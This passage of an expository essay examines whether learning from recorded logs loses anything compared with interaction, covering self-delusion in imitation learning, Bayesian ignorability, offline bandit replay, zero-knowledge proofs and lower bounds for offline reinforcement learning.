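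*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an imitator copies an expert who knows something the imitator doesn't. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and he opens that box. The log records which box he opened and what he found, but not what he had been told. He finds the prize in every entry, half the time in box 1 and half the time in box 2.

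A model trained on this log is an excellent predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once he opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because he opens box 1 only if the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's probabilities of opening box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. Suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to its history, and applies the same formula. The result is a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been the same for box 2 if the model had picked that. This happens because the model applies the formula to its own guess as if an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

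To avoid the error, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention. It picks box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so this probability replaces the expert's:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The guess provides no information about the boxes, so the chance of finding the prize stays at one half. The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice of box.

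Over many steps, self-delusion also affects what the imitator does. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If an imitator that doesn't know which is best plays machine 3 and wins nothing, its estimate of the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if it also treats its own choice as evidence, the estimate rises to 33%. This is because an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss would be only a third as likely. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best, compared with each other machine.

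In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, such an imitator played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In two of three runs, it mostly played a wrong machine. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines at first, then chose the best one in at least four of the last five rounds in each of three runs.

As in MountainCar, the previous action is a misleading cue here, and the imitator tends to repeat it. Hiding the action would not be enough, because the imitator needs to remember which machine it played to learn anything from the payout.

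### Expert labels on the imitator's own actions

Ortega and colleagues fix the problem by letting the imitator act during training while the expert, who knows the hidden fact, names the action he would have taken. The penalty depends on the probability the imitator gave to the expert's action, not on the action it took. For example, the expert answers "machine 1" whether the imitator played machine 3 or machine 5. Because the imitator's choices do not depend on the hidden fact, it learns that only the payouts help it predict the expert's answers.

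This is close to DAgger but addresses a different problem. DAgger corrects drift, which matters little if the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that the bias from a hidden variable remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

Recorded demonstrations can't provide the same training. Suppose that in a recorded episode the expert starts with machine 1, while the imitator chooses machine 3. The record doesn't show what machine 3 would have paid then. Switching to another episode that starts with machine 3 would not solve the problem, because a different machine may have been best in that episode. Even a log of every possible sequence of plays and payouts would have this problem. To learn from such a log, the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

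No remedy is needed if the imitator can see what the expert knew. Ordinary cloning would work if the boxes were glass, for example. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task. The harm can also be small when the hidden fact is only partly visible, provided the environment's responses reveal more about it than the expert's actions do. If the expert had played the best slot machine only twice as often as each of the others, the imitator would have correctly treated a loss on machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 was not the best.

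### Doing without the expert

An imitator can also correct its expectations by seeing the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The experts in the log knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small model trained on their games learned the ten fixed positions, but it also learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the other five, even though it could only guess them.

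The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probability of success and the true one fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that learned from random play without the expert log succeeded in 0.05% of games. Most of the skill therefore came from the log, and the retraining mainly corrected the model's overconfidence.

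Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, use interaction to recover information that the demonstrators had and the imitator lacks. In their example, the logged drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that a camera can't see. An imitator that happens to be driving fast may take its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

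In their method, the imitator first explores the environment, and an inference model learns to estimate the hidden variable from how the environment responds. For the driver, this would mean judging the ice from how the car slides. The exploring policy doesn't know the hidden variable, so its actions contain no information about it, and the inference model learns to rely on the responses alone. The researchers then use this model to add an estimate of the hidden variable to the expert's recorded episodes. The imitator learns to copy the expert's actions with this estimate as an extra input. When it acts, it updates the estimate after each step. The researchers alternate between these stages, using the improved imitator to explore each time.

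On the slot machines, the method closely matched the policy that treats its actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues also tested a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. They generated new expert episodes throughout training, so a shortage of demonstrations couldn't explain any failure. Their method clearly outperformed ordinary cloning on all three. It matched DAgger on the lander and the running robot and came close on the four-legged robot. The four-legged robot sometimes set off in the wrong direction, and DAgger's expert labels probably helped it learn to turn back. GAIL beat ordinary cloning only on the lander.

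The method needs no expert queries or rewards, but the learner still has to act in the environment. It also assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout an episode, which would not hold for a road with patches of ice. It may not help when the learner reaches states that are missing from the expert's log, since an imitator that knows about the ice still doesn't know how the expert would recover from a skid.

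Vuorio and colleagues prove that a log alone can be enough under much stronger conditions. The log must contain infinitely many episodes of infinite length, and in each one the expert must take every action in every state infinitely often. A long record of the expert at the slot machines would meet the condition on actions, because he plays even the bad machines 10% of the time. The payouts would eventually show which machine is best. The expert with the two boxes never opens the one with the frog, so logging more of his episodes would not help.

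## Does a complete record of an interaction lose anything?

Most of the imitators in the last section that overcame a misleading log did so by acting for themselves. But an engineer could have recorded everything that happened while they acted, and that recording would have been a log. This is the standard reply to claims that interaction offers something logs cannot, and its strongest form is hard to fault.

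### The argument from recording

Suppose a computer program learns to drive on a skid pan. Everything it learns from reaches it as numbers, and an engineer can save all of them, along with every action the program takes. The program also makes random choices, but it generates them from a *seed*, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. Its policy at the end of the day is therefore a function of the record and the seed:

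final policy = F(record, seed)

A year later, after the car has been scrapped and the skid pan has closed, the engineer can run the program's learning procedure, F, on the record again and get exactly the same policy. If the interaction had supplied information that the record lacks, the second run would produce a different policy.

The argument applies to any environment and any method of learning, but only if the record is complete. A film of a person's driving lesson leaves out the pull of the steering wheel, so someone who studies the film lacks information that the driver had. This is a fault in the recording that better equipment could correct.

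The argument also depends on running the record through the same learning procedure that produced it. A different learner might learn less from the same experience, as a later section discusses. How the original learner chose its actions determines whether even an ideal reader can draw the same conclusions from the record as that learner did.

### Why the choices cancel

Let θ stand for whatever the learner doesn't know about the world, a_t for its action at step t, and o_t for what it then observes, including any reward. Suppose the learner bases each choice only on what the record already contains, plus the random numbers from its seed. If θ is true, the probability of the whole record is:

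P(record | θ) = Π π(a_t | earlier record) · P(o_t | earlier record, a_t, θ)

The symbol Π means that we multiply the terms for all the steps. The π terms don't contain θ, because the learner would have made each choice with the same probability whatever θ was, given the same earlier record. Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by the prior probability P(θ) and divides by the sum of the same product over every possible value of θ. The π terms appear as a common factor above and below the line, so they cancel:

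P(θ | record) = P(θ) · Π P(o_t | earlier record, a_t, θ) / Σ P(θ′) · Π P(o_t | earlier record, a_t, θ′)

Suppose a driver doesn't know whether a hired car has winter or summer tyres, and considers them equally likely. On ice, the car stops in time on 80% of attempts with winter tyres and on 40% with summer tyres. He brakes twice on ice, stopping in time the first time and overshooting the second. The probability of these results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with winter tyres and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with summer tyres, so the probability that the car has winter tyres falls from 50% to 40%.

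Including the driver's choices leaves the answer at 40%. If he chose the ice over a dry road with probability 0.5 the first time and 0.3 the second, both figures are multiplied by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. They become 0.024 and 0.036, and their ratio stays the same. A bolder driver with the same notes would also reach 40%, as would a passenger who read them afterwards.

The result changes if an instructor who knows which tyres are fitted picks the surface. Suppose he picks ice 90% of the time with winter tyres and 10% of the time with summer tyres. Two choices of ice are then strong evidence of winter tyres. The figures become 0.16 × 0.81 and 0.24 × 0.01, and the probability of winter tyres rises to 98%. The imitator with the two boxes went wrong by treating its own choice as this kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers normally avoid the error without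 trying, because they treat the agent as outside the probabilistic model.

The record therefore supports the same conclusions no matter who acted, as long as nobody's choice depended on relevant facts missing from the record, such as the hockey players' injuries. The proof also describes a reader who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, which a neural network in training does not do.

### Ignorability

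Statisticians reached the same condition by studying missing data. A log shows what followed the action taken, and the results of the other possible actions are missing. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. For Bayesian inference, the data must be *missing at random*, which roughly means that the chance of a gap depends only on values the analyst has. The parameters of the process must also be *distinct* from θ, so that knowing how the gaps arose provides no information about θ. The driver's choices meet both conditions.

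Rubin's *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (1978) applied this approach to experiments. Rubin calls a mechanism *ignorable* if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. The driver's way of picking a surface is ignorable, but the instructor's is ignorable only if someone records which tyres the car had. If the mechanism is not ignorable, the analyst has to model it, and the conclusions become sensitive to prior assumptions. They can also be sensitive to those assumptions when the mechanism is ignorable. Rubin recommends randomised experiments because they limit this sensitivity in a valid Bayesian analysis.

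Some analysts want to know how often a method would mislead them if they repeated the whole study many times. According to Rubin's 1976 paper, they can ignore the missing-data process only if a further condition holds. For example, a learner might play a slot machine that pays out half the time, stopping if the first play loses and playing once more if it wins. Over many repetitions, half of the records show a payout rate of 0%, a quarter show 50% and a quarter show 100%. These rates average 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%. An analyst who uses this average will underestimate the payout rate, and needs to know the learner's stopping rule to correct the error.

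Bayes' rule needs no such correction, but the choice of prior can still cause problems. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), a paper on clinical trials that change course as data come in, concludes that analysts must think carefully about how other parameters of the trial enter the prior. A record meant to serve every kind of analyst should therefore include the rule the learner used to choose its actions and decide when to stop.

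### Does an experiment confirm more than an observation?

Cancellation seems to conflict with the common view that experiments are better evidence than observations of the same facts. Okasha (2011) uses Bayes' rule to defend a version of that view in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws*. Someone who already knows that an object is of type F, and then learns that it has property G, must become more confident that all objects of type F have property G, unless they were already certain that this claim was true or false. Someone who learns both facts together may become less confident of the claim.

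Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all the ravens in a wood are black, and she thinks the wood is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the first kind, 1% of the birds are ravens and all of them are black. In the second, half the birds are ravens and 80% of those are black. If a random bird flies past and is a black raven, her confidence that all the ravens are black drops from 50% to about 2%, because that sighting had a probability of 1% in the first kind of wood and 40% in the second. If a warden instead hands her a covered cage that she knows contains a raven from the wood, and she uncovers a black bird, her confidence rises from 50% to 56%.

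Okasha considers an objection to the distinction. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whether one learns two facts together or in turn. When the bird flies past, learning that it is a raven reduces her confidence to 2.0%, and learning that it is black raises it to 2.4%, the same figure she would have reached by learning both at once. He replies that the last step is still a confirmation. He also argues that an experimenter who adds salt to pure water doesn't learn in the Bayesian sense that the water is impure, because until then he was certain that it was pure. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because water can be pure at noon and salty at one o'clock, so the two statements don't contradict each other if we date them.

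Okasha's most important point for the question of recording is his concession that the scientist's state of knowledge matters, not the physical manipulation. Okasha counts Arthur Eddington's expedition to observe the 1919 solar eclipse as an experiment because Eddington deliberately put himself in a position where certain observations would support Einstein's theory, though he changed nothing in the sky.

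A later reader can be in the same position as the experimenter if the notes record how the observation was made. They must show that the bird was known to be a raven before anyone saw its colour, because a reader who sees only "black raven" can't tell whether the 2% or the 56% figure applies. The cancellation proof also depends on separating what the learner chose, which goes into the π terms, from what it observed, which goes into the other terms.

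### Replaying a log to a new learner

Engineers often want to know how a new learner would have performed in place of the one that was logged. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, solved this problem for a panel on Yahoo!'s front page, where a program picks a news article for each visitor. Testing a new program on real visitors is expensive and may annoy them, but the log shows only whether a visitor clicked on the article displayed, not whether she would have clicked on a different one.

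Their method uses a log in which the site picked articles at random with equal probabilities. The new learner goes through the log visit by visit, receives the information about each visitor, and picks an article. If the pick matches the article in the log, the method gives the learner the record of whether the visitor clicked, and the learner adds the visit to its history. If it doesn't match, the method discards the visit and the learner's history stays unchanged.

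With K articles, the chance of a match is 1/K, whatever the learner picks and whoever the visitor is, so the visits that remain are a fair sample. With 10 articles, about 100,000 of a million visits remain. Li and colleagues prove that every history of visits, picks and clicks has the same probability in the replay as it would have had live, provided that visits are independent and come from an unchanging distribution.

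The researchers had a log of about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009. About 20 articles were available at any time, so a replayed policy would pick the same article as the one logged in roughly 2 million visits. The click rates from the replay were very close to those the same policy had achieved with real visitors, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole.

They also tested three programs that kept learning as they ran. The live site sometimes had to show a particular article for business reasons, and the log didn't record when. To allow for this, they divided each program's click rate in the replay by its live click rate, then plotted one program's daily ratios against another's. If the business rules affected all programs equally, the slope should be 1. The slope was 1.019 for two simple programs over 16 days, and 1.113 over 18 days when one of the two programs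 tailored its picks to individual visitors.

A replay shows only one possible run of a learner, and runs can vary. Li and colleagues describe a learner that permanently selects either a good article or a bad one, depending on its first visitor. Its average click rate is 50%, but any single replay gives either 0% or 100%. Realistic learners varied much less. When the researchers replayed each of three learners 100 times on random halves of one day's log, the standard deviation of the click rate was at most about 2.4% of its average.

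Replay works less well when the world changes. According to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014), a news story stays active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls as it ages. Because replay discards visits, stories age more between the visits the learner can use. If a story gets 20,000 visits before it goes stale and there are 20 stories to choose from, a live learner can use all 20,000 but a replayed one gets about 1,000. A longer log doesn't help, because later visits concern different stories.

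Sites rarely pick at random with equal probabilities. When the probabilities differ, an analyst can generalise the method used for the coach's lottery by weighting each result by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's. This works badly for actions the old policy rarely took. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) gives the example of an action with a probability of 1%, which has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a log of 100 entries. A single appearance can then count as much as 100 ordinary entries. In a log of 21 million entries from the advertising company Criteo, the largest weight was 49,000.

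Yahoo!'s problem also has a horizon of one. Discarding one visit doesn't affect the next, so the method can build a history from the visits that remain. In a longer episode, the learner has to match the log at every step, because later states depend on earlier actions. With two equally likely actions and 10 steps, a given sequence of choices matches about one episode in 1,024, so a million episodes yield fewer than 1,000 matches. With 30 steps, the chance of a match is less than one in a billion.

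### One log for every learner?

The recording argument proves that for every interaction, some log contains it. To show that learners never need to interact, it would have to prove that a single log could replace every interaction. Similarly, any driver can write down the route he took, but nobody's notes contain the routes that all other drivers would have taken.

A second learner might need different information because it would have asked different questions. The same learner would also have asked different questions in a different world. For example, a driver whose car pulls to one side when it brakes checks the wheels on that side next. Someone who knows exactly how the driver thinks but not what is wrong with the car can't prepare the right log in advance. Somebody has to interact with the car first, and after that the recording can replace further interaction for readers with the same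 question.

In principle, a log could record the answer to every question. If a driver can turn left or right at each of 30 junctions, a log of every sequence of turns would have 2³⁰ branches, about 1.07 billion. If each drive took half an hour, recording them one after another would take more than 61,000 years. Where results depend on chance, each branch would also need many recordings.

If a log contained the result of every choice a learner could make at each turn, the learner could look up the results as it went and would miss nothing. Some log can therefore always hold the information from a finite series of choices. So any test of whether interaction provides more information than a log has to specify where the log came from. Most real logs cover only a few of the possible sequences of choices, picked by someone with other purposes.

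### Simulators as stored answers

A town can be mapped without driving every route, because many routes lead to the same junction and the streets leaving it don't depend on how the driver got there. If the town has 500 junctions with two turnings at each, 1,000 entries are enough to work out where any of a billion sequences of turns leads. A Markov decision process likewise assumes that what can happen next depends on the current state and the action taken, not on how that state was reached.

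A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an action and calculates what follows, so it can give answers that nobody has recorded individually. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages but determine the position after any sequence of legal moves. A simulator can be a fixed file, like a log, but a learner that uses one is still learning interactively because its choices determine which answers it gets. Counting simulators as recorded data makes the recording argument much easier to defend, but it also means accepting that the learner is interacting with the recording.

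The saving depends on the assumptions. If some streets close at rush hour, the map of the town needs separate entries for different times of day. Li and colleagues chose replay over a simulator because simulators of real visitors are hard to build and always misrepresent them somewhat. A simulator fitted to a log also contains no more evidence than the log does. If all the driving in the log took place on dry summer roads, the simulator's answers about ice will come from the modeller's assumptions. A simulator fitted only to the hockey coach's records could repeat the mistaken 42%.

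### A tape that proves nothing to a court

Cryptographers have designed interactions whose recordings are useless as evidence to anyone who didn't take part. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one person convinces another that he knows a secret without revealing it. *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, illustrates the idea with a cave that forks into two passages, both apparently dead ends. A hidden door connects the ends and opens only to someone who says the magic words.

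Mick Ali wants to show that he knows the words. He goes into the cave alone and takes either passage. A television reporter then walks to the fork, tosses a coin, and calls out which passage Mick should come back through. If Mick is in the other one, he has to use the words to get through the door. Someone who didn't know the words would succeed half the time, so their chance of succeeding 40 times in a row would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Mick succeeds all 40 times, and the camera films every attempt.

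A rival reporter then makes the same film with an actor who doesn't know the words. He films until he has 40 successes, which takes about 80 attempts, and cuts the failures. The case goes to court, and neither the judges nor the experts can tell the tapes apart. The first reporter is convinced that Mick knows the secret, but he can't convince anyone else.

Quisquater and colleagues add a simpler trick, in which the rival and his actor agree in advance on a list of 40 coin tosses, so that there are no failed attempts to cut from the film. This would work even in a cave with a million million passages, where a single success would convince an honest reporter. Filming until the actor got lucky would take far too long in such a cave.

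The reporter has the same footage of Mick as a viewer does, but he also knows that he tossed the coins himself and that nobody removed any scenes. Each success therefore doubles his odds that Mick knows the words. Suppose the viewer believes there is a 10% chance that Mick and the reporter would fake the tape if Mick didn't know the words. The tape is then at most ten times as likely if Mick knows the words as if he doesn't, so it can't multiply the viewer's odds by more than 10, however many scenes it contains. If the viewer could be sure that the coins were fair and the tape uncut, the tape would convince him as fully as it convinced the reporter.

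Only part of this applies to learning from logs. The rival can fake Mick's tape without knowing the magic words, so nobody can learn the words from it. But nobody can reliably fake an accurate log of how a particular car brakes on ice without knowing how it brakes. A genuine log of braking tests therefore contains information about the car, and a reader who trusts it can learn what the driver learned.

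The difficulty that does carry over is knowing where a log came from. Suppose a manufacturer records 80 emergency stops, of which 40 fail, and publishes only the 40 successes. Each published entry is true, but a reader would conclude that the car always stops. Rubin's 1978 analysis covers this case too, since it requires both the mechanism that records the data and the one that assigns the treatments to be ignorable. Here a stop's outcome determines whether it enters the published data, and the reader never sees the failures. A person who tested the car himself would have only a 3% chance of making five stops without a failure. The manufacturer could also prepare the car for a known list of tests, as the rival prepared his actor, so the tester should choose his tests at random on the day.

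## How much does it cost a learner not to choose what it sees?

Even an accurate and complete log contains only the tests that somebody chose to run. A learner that would have chosen other tests may need a very long log to get the information it is missing. Researchers have worked out how long the log must be for some problems.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) compares several ways of learning a single number, an unknown cut-off on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the cut-off have the label 0, and all others have the label 1. Suppose a learner wants to narrow the cut-off down to an interval 0.001 wide.

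In *active learning*, the learner picks the points and someone else labels them. It asks about 0.5 first. If the label is 1, the cut-off is no higher than 0.5, so it asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so the interval is 1/1,024 wide after 10 questions.

A log of n random labelled points shows only that the cut-off lies between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. This gap is about 2/n wide on average, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 points. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) gives the general rule that the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore requires a log a thousand times as long, whereas an active learner needs only 10 more questions.

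A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 0.372 needs just two examples, such as 0.3715 labelled 0 and 0.3725 labelled 1. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes the *teaching dimension*, a measure of how much data it takes to teach something when the teacher picks the examples. A teacher who also knows how the learner works has more power over it. If the learner always guesses the midpoint between the nearest points with different labels, she can make it guess 0.6 by showing it 0.3 and 0.9, both correctly labelled. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that the teacher could be an adversary.

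A learner can therefore do better with a log than with interaction, but only if someone already knew what the learner needed. The teacher had to find the cut-off herself, perhaps by asking 10 questions, and her two points would be of little use to a learner looking for a different cut-off.

### A lock with twenty steps

When actions determine which states come next, a learner usually has to reach a state before it can ask about it. A combination lock shows how this can slow learning. The lock has 20 steps with two buttons at each, only one of which is right. A wrong button ends the episode with a visible failure, and 20 right ones open the lock.

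An interactive learner presses either button at the first step. If it fails, the other button must be right, so it presses that one in the next episode. It fails at most once at each step, so it needs at most 21 episodes to open the lock, and 11 on average.

In a log of random presses, half the episodes end at the first step and a quarter at the second. Only one in 2¹⁹ (524,288) reaches the last step. A log of a million episodes contains about two that do, and the learner needs about 1.6 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one. Nearly all the episodes repeat what the first few dozen already showed about the early steps.

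The interactive learner's advantage depends on seeing where it went wrong. An ordinary padlock gives no sign until the whole code is correct, so with one of this size the learner would have to try up to 1,048,576 codes, and more than 500,000 on average. Interaction would then help it very little. The size of the log's disadvantage also depends on who pressed the buttons. If that person knew the code, one recorded episode would be enough for any learner that could copy it exactly.

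### The best log that ignorance allows

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used locks like this to prove a limit on the best log that anyone could plan in advance. The planner picks a policy without knowing how the environment works. The policy can be random, but it can depend only on the current state, so it can't adapt to earlier results. Suppose there are S states, A actions in each state and H steps in an episode, and the learner wants to come within ε of the best policy, with ε below 1/2. With δ as the probability of failure that it will accept, the number of episodes it needs is at least of order:

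A^min(S − 1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

The lock has 21 states, one for each step and one for failure, so the first factor is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any policy the planner picks, there is a lock on which the right button at every step is the one the policy presses least often. With A buttons, the policy presses that one at most 1/A of the time, so at most one episode in A^H presses the right button at every step. The last button gives a noisy reward that averages either +1 or −1, and the learner needs enough of these rare episodes to tell which.

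Favouring some buttons makes the worst case worse. If the policy presses one of two buttons 80% of the time at every step, there is a 20-step lock that it opens only once in about 95 trillion (5²⁰) episodes. A planner who has to allow for every possible lock can therefore do no better than press each button with equal probability.

Starting with a good policy does not help either. Xiao and colleagues prove that even if the logging policy is within 2ε of the best one, halving the shortfall can still take exponentially many episodes. The missing reward may depend on a sequence of actions that the good policy hardly ever completes.

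The learner needs far fewer samples if the planner can put the environment into any state and try any action there. The number of samples then grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. On the lock, the planner could test each step separately and schedule all 20 tests before seeing any results. The log of random presses has to be so large because the presses can reach the late steps only through the early ones.

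### A reward in an unknown direction

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle and still found an exponential gap. His planner can name any state-action pairs or policies, and each query returns exact rewards and probabilities, as in Johnson and colleagues' model. The planner is told which environments the learner might face, but not which one is real. The result, like Xiao and colleagues' theorem, therefore limits what a learner can get from even the best log fixed in advance.

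The environments have no last step, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a *discount factor* just below 1. The learner also knows that the best policy's values are *linear*, which means that each value is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, but it doesn't know the weights.

In one of Zanette's constructions, a safe action brings a reward of 1/2. Every other action is an arrow in d-dimensional space, and there is a secret direction w. In one type of environment, arrows that point almost exactly along w bring a reward, and the best of them is worth 1 in total. In the other type, no arrow is worth anything. Arrows that aren't close to w bring an immediate reward of zero in both types, so the learner can't work out which type it is in from a log that contains no arrow close to w. Whether it then takes the safe action or follows w, it loses 1/2 in one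 of the two types.

Finding w is easy. The probability that an arrow leads to a second turn depends on how closely the arrow points along w. An arrow of length γ along the first axis therefore gives the first coordinate of w, and d such arrows, one along each axis, give the whole direction. An interactive learner then tries w, so it needs d + 1 queries. A learner with a log can find w from the same d entries, but it can't then try w because the log is already fixed.

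The planner would have to cover every direction to be sure of including an arrow close to w. With d = 21 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's bound comes to more than 200 billion different arrows, compared with 22 queries for the interactive learner. Repeating a smaller set of arrows doesn't help, because each query already gives an exact answer.

This gap exists only when the horizon is infinite. Zanette notes that with H steps and linear values, a planner can solve the problem with d × H exact queries. If the states and actions are few enough to list, one exact query for each state-action pair is enough, so the 20-step lock would be easy under his rules.

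### A log that covers too much

Most people who work with logs did not plan them. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, asked whether a log can be bad even when its coverage is good by the usual measure. That measure, *concentrability*, is like the ratio C* from the first section, but it takes the largest ratio over all policies instead of the ratio for the best policy alone. They also assumed that the learner has a short list of candidate value functions that includes the true one. They proved that these two conditions are not enough, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured in 2019.

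Their example works like a lottery. A player can take 37.5p or draw a ticket from a drum. There are a billion possible ticket numbers, but only some of them are in the drum. The player may be in either of two worlds:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all numbers that are in the drum | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a ticket from the drum wins £1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a number outside the drum brings a token | 3/4 | 1/2 |
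| Chance that a random number wins £1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Chance that a random number brings a token | 3/8 | 3/8 |

A ticket from the drum is worth 25p on average in world A and 50p in world B, so the player should draw only in world B. She can find out which world she is in by drawing 100 tickets and seeing whether about 25 or about 50 win.

The log consists of separate steps instead of whole games. Some entries show which number came out of the drum, and others show what happened to a number picked at random from the full billion. None shows what a token is worth. The last two rows of the table are the same in both worlds, so the overall frequencies don't help the learner tell the worlds apart. The learner could compare entries about the same number, but a log of 10,000 entries has less than a 2% chance of containing any number twice.

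Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that every method that learns from logged data needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples on problems like this, where S is the number of states. This holds even with only two actions, two candidate value functions and a concentrability of at most 16. The number of samples needed by a learner that chooses its own data doesn't depend on S, so the gap grows without limit as S increases.

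They call the cause *over-coverage*. The log includes numbers that no player could ever draw, and the learner can't tell which ones they are. This version of the theorem therefore concerns a bad log, and a log that followed each ticket from the drum to its result would settle the question after a few dozen games. In a second theorem, real policies produce all the data, but the log still consists of separate steps. The number of samples must then grow either with a power of S or exponentially with the concentrability or the effective horizon. The researchers left open whether logs of whole episodes would avoid the limit in general.

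### When is coverage enough?

With a modest number of states, a log is enough if it visits every relevant state-action pair often. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Yin and colleagues in which the number of episodes needed is about H³/(d_m · ε²), where d_m is the logging policy's smallest probability of visiting any pair. This is consistent with the lock, where random presses produce the right button at the last step in one episode in 2²⁰, so 1/d_m is over a million. The result by Yin and colleagues assumes a good log, whereas Xiao and colleagues ask whether a planner with no knowledge of the environment could have produced one.

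When there are too many states to list, the learner needs further assumptions. One is *completeness*. If the learner uses any of its candidate value functions to recalculate each action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, the result must also be one of its candidates. In the lottery, using a candidate from one world in the other gives values that depend on which numbers are in the drum, so a complete set of candidates would have to allow for every possible drum.

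Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe a stronger coverage condition that requires the log to include every state that could follow any action in any state, even states that no policy would ever reach. The lottery log fails this condition because it has no entry for cashing in a token. If nothing in the environment is random, the original two conditions are enough.

Whether these conditions hold depends on facts about the environment that the learner may not know. An interactive learner that finds it has too little data about some state can go back and collect more. A learner with a fixed log can at best notice the gap and avoid policies that depend on it, as MILO did by penalising actions for which its models' predictions differed.

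### Learning in a few rounds

A learner that can revise its plan once or twice falls between these extremes. Johnson and colleagues' scale, which counts rounds of data collection, works for the cut-off and the lock as well. The table shows how many questions or episodes are enough in the worst case:

| Rounds | Questions to find the cut-off | Episodes to learn the lock's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 524,288 |
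| 2 | 62 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

With a single round, the learner has to space its questions evenly along the line. With two, it can use 31 questions to divide the line into 32 parts and another 31 to divide the part that contains the cut-off. On the lock, the first round can try every combination of the first nine buttons in 512 episodes. One of these episodes reaches the tenth step, and its result there shows which button is right. The second round does the same for the other ten steps. Most of the reduction in questions and episodes comes from adding the second round, and going beyond ten rounds doesn't reduce them further.

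Zanette's problem also becomes easy with two rounds, since the learner can find w in the first and try it in the second. Johnson and colleagues prove that no fixed number of rounds is always enough if the total number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features, d. For some problems with linear values, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to log log d.

In their construction, each query gives the learner an equation that links the value of one action to the value of what follows. The environment can be set up so that these equations provide no information in some directions. At least d^(1/4) directions remain unknown after one round, and at least d^(1/16) after two. If these formulas held exactly for d = 65,536, 16 directions would remain after one round and 2 after two. The learner can see which directions remain and aim its next queries at them, but if many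 remain, a polynomial number of queries can't cover them all.

The growth is extremely slow, with log log d rising only from 1.2 at d = 30 to 2.6 at d = 1,000,000. The theorem also applies only to problems with an infinite horizon, a discount factor above about 0.87 and an infinite set of actions. For finding the best policy, Johnson and colleagues prove it only for learners that name state-action pairs directly, and it no longer applies if the data have good coverage. They don't know whether log log d rounds would be enough. They cite work by other researchers on a class of finite-horizon problems with simpler dynamics, where the number of rounds doesn't depend on d.

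### When should the gap count as a difference in kind?

By the first section's test of information, the lock shows no difference in kind, because an endless log of random presses would contain the code. Zanette's problem comes closer to showing one, because a log limited to a billion different arrows would not settle the question, however often it repeated them. But a large enough set of different arrows would settle it, so in both cases the gap is in sample efficiency.

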